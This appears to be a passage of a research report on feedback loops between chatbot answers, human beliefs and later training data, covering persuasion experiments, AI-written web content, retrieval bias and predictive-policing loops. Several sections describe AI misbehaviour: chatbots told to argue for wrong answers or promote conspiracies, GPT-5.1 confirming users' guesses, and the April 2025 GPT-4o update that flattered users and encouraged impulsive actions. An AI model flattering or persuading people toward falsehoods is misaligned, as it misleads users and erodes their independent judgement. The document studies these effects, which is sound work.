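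The evidence is better for keeping an archive of text from before chatbots, at least as protection against model collapse. In experiments by Shumailov and colleagues and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, models deteriorated much less when the original text stayed in the training data.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, very slow updating works much like an archive, because the AI keeps giving answers based on what people believed before they heard from it. Slow updating nearly closed the gap between Anna and Ben when their training weights were equal. With nine tenths of the weight on Anna, it made the gap larger than any faster system did. An archive preserves the balance of the old text, including any flaws in that balance, so people who wrote little online before chatbots stay underrepresented.

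Old text also doesn't cover new events, so an archive is most useful for facts that rarely change and as a reference point. A developer could compare a new model's answers with the archive and investigate any differences, without assuming that the older text is right.

### Keeping several independent models

If people consult different models, they may notice when the answers disagree. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the case of several global systems to future research, but their equations are easy to extend to a second chatbot. Suppose one chatbot gives Anna 0.9 of the training weight and the other gives Ben 0.9. If Anna and Ben rely equally on both, with the same total reliance of 0.2 and slow updating, their gap is 0.10, the same as with one evenly weighted chatbot, because the opposite biases cancel out.

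Most of the gain disappears if each person uses only the chatbot that learned mainly from them. The gap is then 0.21, compared with 0.25 without AI. If both chatbots give Anna 0.9 of the weight, having two is no better than having one.

The independence of models therefore matters more than their number. Models from different companies may still learn from the same web pages or from one another's synthetic data. If this makes their errors related, three chatbots that agree may provide little more evidence than one, as with the related reports in Shao and colleagues' calculation.

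### What developers ask of their models

Some developers also address users' independence in their published rules. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Part of its reasoning is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to steer users towards an agenda and to describe the significant views on contested questions fairly.

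Both companies have partly measured compliance. In late 2025, each published tests of political bias in its models' answers. The companies designed these tests themselves, and the tests grade single answers. A model could pass by giving everyone the same balanced summary, even if users came to think more alike. Measuring the effect on independent judgement would require following users over time and comparing them with people whose chatbot had different instructions.

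In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, relying less on AI isn't always better. With slow updating and equal training weights, halving Anna's and Ben's reliance widens the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.14, because the chatbot does less to pool their measurements. When the training weights favour Anna, halving their reliance narrows the gap from 0.34 to 0.31. A rule that encourages independent thinking would do more good if it also led Anna and Ben to measure the spring again, which people in the model never do.

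## Whether AI answers change what people believe and write

Qiu et al. and Acemoglu et al. both build their models around a number for how much people adopt from an AI system, but neither group measured it. Other researchers have measured related quantities, such as how often people switch to a chatbot's answer, how far their opinions move and which words they pick up. The results range from a shift of a few percentage points to nine in ten people changing their answer. Some of this variation depends on how much people already know about the question.

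### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were deliberately tricky, and people got about half of them right, no better than guessing. Each person then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with a chatbot, and answered those questions again.

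Jones and colleagues told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued only for right answers with some people and only for wrong ones with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. The table shows how many people then switched to the chatbot's answer.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched, if the chatbot had always been right | Switched, if it had always been wrong |
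|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One the person was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One the person was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the right answer after every conversation relied less on a chatbot that had misled them. Without that feedback, the chatbot's four wrong answers didn't reduce its influence at all. In the third experiment, people began the fifth conversation with a correct answer and 95% confidence on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong one. Even so, 38% to 48% of those without feedback gave up the correct answer. (The difference between those two figures could be chance.)

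These rates are probably near the upper end for ordinary use. Jones and colleagues instructed the chatbot to persuade and allowed it to lie, and participants weren't supposed to look anything up. The feedback was also unusually good, since it was immediate and always correct.

The chatbot's explanations made a large difference. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single line naming the answer, 17% of people switched instead of 42%.

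In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) found that bare recommendations also had a modest effect. They showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked them to estimate, before and after seeing an AI assistant's verdict, how likely each person was to be over 21. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved an average of seven percentage points towards the AI's verdict. They hardly moved when the AI confirmed a firm belief, and moved furthest when it contradicted one.

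This pattern doesn't fit the lock-in model well, because people in that model move less the more certain they are. It is closer to the averaging in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where people further from the AI's view move more. But confident people in the experiments of Jones and colleagues were less likely to switch sides.

An AI system can still influence people who have seen it fail. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people an open box with $1 in it and a closed box, and let them take both or only the closed one. The closed box held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would leave the dollar, and nothing otherwise. Since the prediction was already fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Yet more than 40% left the dollar, compared with 15% when a random draw had determined what was in the closed box. In a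 version with five rounds, the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, so anyone who left the dollar saw that the prediction was wrong. Even so, 31% left the dollar in the last round.

### A chatbot that agrees

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment with 557 people to test their theory that agreeable chatbots raise confidence without adding knowledge. A chatbot showed each person the numbers 2-4-6 and asked for the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but people can easily assume that they must also go up by two. Over three rounds, people stated their guess and their confidence in it, and the chatbot gave them new sequences.

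When the new sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 ran the game in its usual way. The random sequences lowered people's confidence by 57 points out of 100, while it rose by 5 points with GPT-5.1. Nobody had told GPT-5.1 to agree with people's guesses, but the results were about the same as for a version instructed to confirm every guess.

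If someone guesses that the rule is "goes up by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12, the example fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't show whether the guess is right.

The theory also predicts that if a chatbot picks examples to suit each user's guess, every user becomes surer, but on average the share of users who favour each guess stays the same. If 70% start out thinking that the numbers go up by two, about 70% will still think so afterwards. This kind of agreement makes mistakes harder to correct but not more common, while a chatbot that gives everybody the same wrong answer makes the mistake both harder to correct and more common.

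The game took about five minutes and little depended on it, so the effect may be weaker or stronger for political and medical beliefs.

### Persuasion towards truth and towards error

A 2024 experiment found that belief in conspiracy theories fell substantially after people talked with a chatbot. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence alone could do little to change such beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the study in two experiments with 2,193 people, removing possible causes of the effect one by one.

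Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. After a conversation with a chatbot that argued against the theory, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. It fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

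The effect didn't clearly shrink when the chatbot gave shorter answers, when people knew it was meant to change their minds, or when a single message replaced the conversation, though the experiments could have missed moderate differences. It shrank to 3.8 points when Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or arguments. Trust in AI made some difference, but even people with low trust shifted their beliefs by about 11 points.

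This suggests that people respond to evidence, but false evidence can also persuade them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), chatbots instructed to mislead raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much, on average, as debunking lowered it, though this increase was reversible.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of AI with human persuaders. In its first experiment, on ten British policy questions, AI systems moved people's agreement by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. In a later experiment, professional canvassers moved agreement by 6.9 points.

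Much of the AI systems' advantage came from how much information they could deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

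### Where truth has an advantage

People are better at resisting false claims about things they know. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first conversation was about a question that people felt sure about. The chatbot persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where people were unsure, it was no more persuasive when it was right.

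Human advisers in the fourth experiment succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. Arguing for a falsehood may lower a chatbot's success rate less than a person's, though the experiment was too small to establish this.

For the return step, what people write matters as well as what they believe. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports more reassuring results on writing. Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories changed private belief by similar amounts, but debunking changed what people were willing to post about three times as much as promoting did. That ratio covers only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. Some models often refused to promote a conspiracy theory, and with those conversations included, the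 ratio was 28 to 1.

### How long a change of opinion lasts

Earlier studies of persuasive chatbots followed participants for only one or two months after the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

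Effects on behaviour faded too. After talking to an AI system, people gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had talked to professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

This fading limits the influence of a single conversation, but it limits the feedback loop less than one might expect. A walker who asks a chatbot about a spring and posts a trip report the next day leaves a page that stays online long after the walker has forgotten the answer. The immediate effect therefore matters more than the lasting one for what people write soon afterwards, though the lasting effect matters more for how they judge later answers. A follow-up of one conversation also doesn't measure how the effects add up when people return to chatbots every week.

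### New words without new beliefs

AI can change what people write without changing what they think. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) counted words in 14 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Certain stylistic words abruptly became more common after chatbots arrived. From the size of the increase, they estimate that language models had processed at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts. A scientist who lets a chatbot polish an abstract can still report the same finding, so the increase doesn't show that scientists' beliefs changed.

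Unscripted speech is a stricter test of influence than writing, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to select unscripted speech. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than this comparison predicted. In a sample covering all topics, it was only 9% higher.

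The rise in "delve" later reversed. In the last six months of data in the revised paper, speakers on science and technology podcasts used the word 15% less often than predicted. The fall began around the time OpenAI released a newer model to free users and the public came to see "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than predicted.

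Yakura and colleagues also tested direct influence by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, people described new pictures on their own. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

Picking up a word is much easier than changing a belief, since "mug" and "cup" don't contradict each other. Words are also easier to drop, because people who learn that "delve" sounds like a chatbot can avoid it, while a belief about spring water picked up from a chatbot doesn't show where it came from.

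### Similar answers from different models

Consulting several models offers less protection if they all give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often do. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. The models therefore had one dominant answer and many rare ones, rather than two main groups. The answers were still very similar, though time was one of the least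 varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Part of the dispute is about which baseline to use. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts, which is bound to be low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the original paper's threshold for close similarity. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity.

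Neither group collected answers from people, who might also usually compare time to a river. Similar metaphors also don't show that models make the same factual mistakes. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt, the answers became more varied, so users can get some variety without waiting for new models.

### How strong the influence step is

The evidence indicates that AI answers strongly influence people on factual questions they can't answer or check themselves. In the experiments, most people adopted the chatbot's answer, whether it was true or false. The influence is weaker on opinions people already hold. One persuasive conversation shifts those opinions by roughly 10 to 15 points out of 100, and in the only long follow-up, about 2 points of the shift remained after most of a year.

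A chatbot that strongly influences people can do a lot of good if it is usually right. Suppose people on their own get 49% of hard questions right, as in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, and nine in ten of those who disagree with a chatbot switch to its answer. If the chatbot is right on 95% of the questions, people's accuracy rises to about 90%. But on the questions it gets wrong, the share of people with the right answer falls from 49% to about 5%, because nearly everyone gives the chatbot's wrong answer.

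Even with a switching rate of 90%, the loop gain could be above or below 1, because it also depends on how many people write down what they have learned. Suppose three web pages make the false claim about the spring, and a chatbot repeats it to 3,000 walkers.

| Walkers who believe the answer | Believers who write a page about it | New pages | New pages per original page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 27 | 9 |
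| 45% | 1 in 100 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The last column is the loop gain if every new page reaches the next model. In this example, the gain stays well above 1 if the chatbot is half as persuasive, but drops below 1 if the share of people who write falls tenfold. Experiments on belief don't measure that share, and the conspiracy study measured only what people were willing to post.

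## Whether AI-shaped text and judgements return to training

The walkers' new pages continue the loop only if a later model is trained on them or reads them. Web crawlers miss many pages, and developers discard much of what the crawlers collect and mix the rest with years of older text. Outsiders can't trace a single claim through this process, but researchers have measured its starting point, the share of the public web that AI has already written.

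### A tenth of the web, or a third

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, analysed 490,000 English-language pages for the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. They drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web made between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive is a common source of training text. A detection program called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and they counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI authorship.

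In July 2026, 10% of pages did. Many of the rest were older than ChatGPT, so no chatbot could have written them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. That figure is closer to what a new crawl adds to a developer's existing collection, but it is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and those pages aren't a random selection.

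The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake. Pew Research Center gives no estimate of how much AI text the detector missed. As a check, the researchers ran 62,370 pages through a commercial model from the same company, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. That figure overstates how well they agree on AI text, because most pages are human-written and easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, was 0.61. Together, the two figures imply that both models flagged a little under half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. The overall percentages of pages they flagged were still reasonably close, so the method is more reliable for estimating how much AI text is on the web as a whole than for judging a single page.

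Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a much higher number in a larger study, the preprint *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive. They also used Open Pangram, but for pages containing English they added Binoculars, a detector that checks how predictable the words are to a pair of language models. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors flag human text, and labelled collections of AI text to measure how much they miss, then corrected for both kinds of error.

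| | Bestvater and colleagues | Visokay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latest snapshot | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Correction for detector errors | None | False alarms and misses |
| English pages with AI text | 10% | 33% |
| All pages with AI text | Not measured | 24% |
| Pages on .com sites | About 10% (English) | 30% (all languages) |
| Pages on .edu and .gov sites | About 1% (English) | About 6% (all languages) |

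AI text that the detector missed probably explains only part of the gap. Open Pangram detected 72% of one standard collection of AI text. If it detected the same share of AI pages in the Pew sample and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the true figure would be about 13%. For the true figure to be 33%, Open Pangram would have had to miss about seven in ten AI pages.

It may have missed more than usual, because Visokay and colleagues seem to have used a more sensitive setting. Their version flagged 2.5% to 7.9% of English pages from before 2022, depending on how prominent the site was. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and found less AI text on shorter pages. It isn't clear whether these differences are enough to explain the gap. For now, the share of English pages that AI has written or edited could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

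Both studies found that the share is rising. In the larger one, it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated AI use statistically across whole collections of documents instead of judging individual pages. They estimated that by late 2024, AI assistance accounted for about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial services and up to 24% in corporate press releases. The estimates had levelled off by then, either because most people who wanted to use AI for this already did, or because text from newer models had become harder to recognise.

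### The edge of the web

AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six tiers by their position in the web's network of links. In the top tier, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the Internet Archive, 12% of pages contained AI text, compared with 28% in the lowest tier. The two lowest tiers hold small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. They account for about four fifths of the total increase in AI text since 2021.

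A page about an obscure spring is more likely to be on a site like these than on Harvard's. The share of AI text in what a crawler finds may therefore be highest for the facts with the fewest independent sources.

### When people use their own words

Detectors recognise AI text by its style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of AI-written documents was on average two standard deviations more varied than that of human ones, and that AI editing leaves no such consistent trace. Detectors also disagree about text that people write together with a language model. When Visokay and colleagues tested essays and scientific texts of this kind, Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%.

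Better detectors might settle such cases, but even a perfect detector would classify a walker's forum post as human-written if the walker had put a chatbot's answer into their own words.

There seems to be no published estimate of how many human-written pages repeat a chatbot's answer, but many people could be writing such pages. Bestvater and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of US adults said they use chatbots, and 24% said they use them daily.

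Under the formula of Wang and colleagues, models learn at full speed as long as more than half of each new batch is real data. Even a modest share of pages that repeat chatbot claims could bring real data below that level. If 35% of new pages contain AI text, and a quarter of the other 65% repeat something a chatbot told the writer, only 49% of new pages are left as real data.

Detectors also make the opposite mistake of flagging text that contains fresh information from people. A customer who has a chatbot draft a complaint about a bank is still reporting first-hand experience, but a detector may flag the complaint. And if people pick up words that chatbots use often, as Yakura and colleagues found that podcasters did, detectors may flag human writing more often than they did on pages from before 2022.

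### From the web to the training set

Before training, developers usually filter spam, menus and pages with little readable text out of the crawled data. Many also use a small model to score the remaining pages for quality. The score mostly reflects how a page is written and what kind of page it resembles, so a well-written trip report with a false claim about the spring can easily pass.

Models used as filters could also favour AI text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) reviews several studies in which language models acting as judges overrated AI-written text. If the models that score web pages do the same, filtering would raise the share of AI text instead of lowering it. How often this happens in commercial training is unknown.

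Developers then remove duplicates, usually by looking for pages that share long sequences of words. This partly corrects double counting. If three sites copied the hiker's post word for word, two of the copies would disappear. But the pages by the walkers who put the chatbot's answer into their own words would all stay, because their wording would differ.

How developers weight the remaining text also affects how much AI text a model learns from. Favouring prominent sites reduces AI's share, and including older pages dilutes it further. Page length has the opposite effect, because longer pages supply more words for training and are more likely to contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30% of pages with at least 300 words, but on only 15% of pages with fewer than 150. AI's share of the words may therefore be higher than its share of the pages, although many of the words on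 an edited page may still be a person's.

Some companies also license text from publishers, which gives them edited material that crawlers can't always reach. But publishers use AI too. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. About 9% of the articles showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

Developers also add AI text to training data on purpose. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it further trains its models on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models". So removing every AI-written page from the web crawl wouldn't keep earlier models' text out of training.

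### What the documentation leaves open

The training-data summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic publish under the EU's AI Act show that all the slow routes back to training are open. The summaries aren't enough to estimate the loop gain, because they list sources but leave out which pages passed the filters and how heavily the developer weighted them. Even the developers can't count the people who repeated a chatbot's answer in their own words, because the pages don't record where the answer came from.

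### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest documented case of users' judgements changing a model involves ratings rather than web pages. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

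OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It later concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

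OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the users' response. It thus treated ratings similar to those that had helped to train the model as evidence that the training had worked.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

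The case is good evidence that ratings can reach a model and change its behaviour, but the effect of the ratings was not isolated. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". It does not report training a version without the ratings for comparison. Nor does it say how long it had collected the ratings, so we can't infer how long this route takes from the few days between release and withdrawal.

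It also doesn't complete the feedback loop. People liked being agreed with long before chatbots, so the ratings needn't reflect anything they had learned from ChatGPT. Ratings could also return a factual mistake to the model. OpenAI caught the flattery quickly because it was conspicuous, but a model that had become slightly more confident about mountain springs would have attracted much less attention.

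### AI-written pages in search results

Retrieval skips training altogether, so filtering and deduplication of training data don't apply. What matters instead is which pages a chatbot's search system picks.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, tested how often chatbots cite AI-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected every source cited in the answers. Their software could read 19,154 of the 26,266 sources, and a Pangram detector classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot.

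The true figure is probably higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same share of the cited sources, about 23% of those sources would be AI-generated.

Most of the AI-written sources came from rarely cited sites. The 25 most cited sites, including Wikipedia, supplied only 3% of these sources. The AI-written sources were mostly scattered across sites, but factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool, supplied 28. The study didn't check whether the AI-written sources were less accurate than the others.

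### Whether search systems prefer AI text

The 16% citation rate for AI-written pages may reflect how many of those pages are available rather than a preference for them in search systems. To test for a preference, researchers give a search system pairs of passages with similar meaning, one written by a person and one by a language model, and see which the system ranks higher.

Many of these tests involve neural retrievers, programs that turn a question and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers best match the question's. Early studies found that such retrievers tended to rank the AI version higher, an effect researchers call source bias. *Perplexity Trap* lists later work that found the bias in recommender systems and question answering too. In the spring example, a chatbot's summary of the hiker's post could outrank the post itself, even though the summary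 adds no evidence.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, which a language model can easily predict. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that perplexity didn't adequately explain the results, and that the preference depended on the retriever's training. Training on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search questions and passages, consistently produced a preference for AI text. Training on another human-written collection, NQ320K, shifted the preference towards human text, and a third collection had no consistent effect.

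*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers a reason why human-written training data could have this effect. Retrievers learn from passages that people marked as relevant or irrelevant to a question. If the relevant passages also tend to share stylistic features, the retriever can learn to reward those features, and AI text may have more of them.

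If this is right, the preference could reinforce itself. Training on AI-written collections reliably strengthened it in the 2026 experiments, so a company that keeps retraining its retriever on recent web pages could make AI text rank higher as such text becomes more common. But the experiments used research retrievers, and commercial search engines also use other signals, such as which sites link to a page. The results for NQ320K suggest that a company could reverse the preference by choosing different training data.

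## What recommender systems and predictive policing show

Recommender systems and predictive policing programs learned from data that their own output had helped create long before chatbots did. Researchers have had more time to study these loops and have run large experiments with real social media users. In simulations of these older systems, errors often grow each time the loop repeats. The social media experiments have mostly found small effects, though one on the platform X found effects that continued after their cause had ended.

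### Drug crime in Oakland

Predictive policing programs forecast where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. They learn from police records, which contain only the crimes that officers found or heard about. A district with more patrols therefore tends to have more recorded crime, even if it has no more crime than other districts.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records from Oakland, California, with an estimate of where people used drugs. The estimate combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere in the city.

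Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor, on the Oakland records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The program only reproduced an imbalance already in the records, so this result doesn't involve a feedback loop. To add a loop, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and included those extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted and untargeted places then kept growing.

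The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no predictions from a real deployment, and there have been few independent reviews because the vendors haven't released their raw data. Critics also objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop would arise even if the drug-use estimate were wrong, because records that were representative at first would become unrepresentative. That is true if more patrols find more crime, but the loop's strength in the simulation comes from the assumed 20%.

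### Two districts with the same crime

How the department turns records into patrols determines whether such a loop amplifies an error. Suppose Northside and Southside have equal crime, and officers would record ten crimes in a full week of patrols in either district. Northside starts with 60 records and Southside with 40. If the department sends every patrol to the district with more records, and officers record only what they find on patrol, Northside gains ten records a week and Southside gains none. After 50 weeks, Northside has 560 of the 600 records, and nothing in the data suggests that the districts have equal crime.

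The table shows Northside's share of the records under this rule and three alternatives.

| Weeks | All patrols go to the higher record | Patrols split in proportion to records | Split, plus residents' reports | Split, with records weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| 50 | 93% | 60% | 52% | 51% |
| 100 | 96% | 60% | 51% | 50% |

If the department splits its patrols in proportion to the records, it sends 60% of them to Northside and finds 60% of the crimes there, so the error stays the same size. The error fades if residents of each district also report ten crimes a week, because those reports don't depend on where the patrols go. But if the department still sent all its patrols to the district with more records, Northside would gain 20 records a week and Southside ten, and Northside's share would settle at about two thirds.

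A language model that always gives the most common answer in its sources is like a police department that sends every patrol to the area with more recorded crime. In Le's model, such an AI needed a much larger share of fresh text to stay accurate.

### Drawing balls from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version of the proportional split that includes chance. An urn holds a red ball for every Northside record and a black ball for every Southside record. Each day, the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends its patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

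If the districts have equal crime, the department never learns this, and the long-run share of red balls depends on chance and the starting numbers. Starting from 60 red and 40 black, the share settles between 55% and 65% about two thirds of the time. Starting from six red and four black, it can settle at almost any value, and Southside gets most of the patrols in about one case in four.

A small real difference in crime rates causes a larger problem. Suppose patrols find crime on 11% of visits to Northside and 10% of visits to Southside. Northside should get about 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the model eventually sends it all of them. This can take an extremely long time. If each district starts with 50 records, Northside's typical share in the model is still only about 59% after a century of daily patrols.

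The process is faster if old records disappear. In a simulation based on the two Oakland regions with the most records, Ensign and colleagues gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the busier region was receiving nearly all the patrols, although it had only 57% of the estimated drug use. The researchers report similar results when records don't disappear, but the model's equations then give the busier region only about 70% of the patrols after 1,000 days.

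Residents' reports reduce the error here too, but don't remove it. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier region about 60% of the patrols, three percentage points too many. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. In practice, as Lum and Isaac note, reporting also depends on how much people trust the police.

### Weighting records by the chance of seeing them

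Ensign and colleagues propose correcting each crime record for the chance that a patrol was there to make it. In the first week of the proportional split, patrols find six crimes in Northside and four in Southside. Dividing each count by the area's share of patrols, 60% for Northside and 40% for Southside, gives ten for both. Because the corrected counts are equal, the old imbalance gradually loses influence, as the last column of the table shows.

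Their version discards records at random instead of dividing. The department keeps each Northside record with a probability of 40% and each Southside record with a probability of 60%, so an average of 2.4 records remains from each district. This changes the data the forecasting program receives but not the program itself. In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, the corrected forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right ratio.

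The correction works only if some patrols go where the forecast predicts less crime. A department that sends every patrol to Northside would have no new Southside records to weight. The correction also doesn't account for how officers record crime. If they record twice the share of offences they see in Northside as in Southside, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime in Northside when the two areas have equal crime.

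### Choices that the system prompted

A recommender system's data can be misleading because they include choices that the system prompted. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches, had a similar problem and consistently overestimated cases from 2011 to 2014. According to a common explanation that Lum and Isaac report, Google had started suggesting flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu, and the program counted those searches as signs of illness.

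Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user picked one item per round, based on how appealing it looked and how high the system had ranked it. An item in second place had to look about 1.7 times as good as the top item for the user to choose it, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times as good. The system then learned from these choices without accounting for how its ranking had influenced them.

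To measure similarity, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system rated most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. They compared this figure with the result for perfect recommendations, since people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

Users became slightly too similar when the recommender system trained only once, but the effect then faded. When it retrained after every round, the choices it had prompted influenced its next recommendations, and similarity kept rising above the ideal level without making users any better off. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most similar to their partner's.

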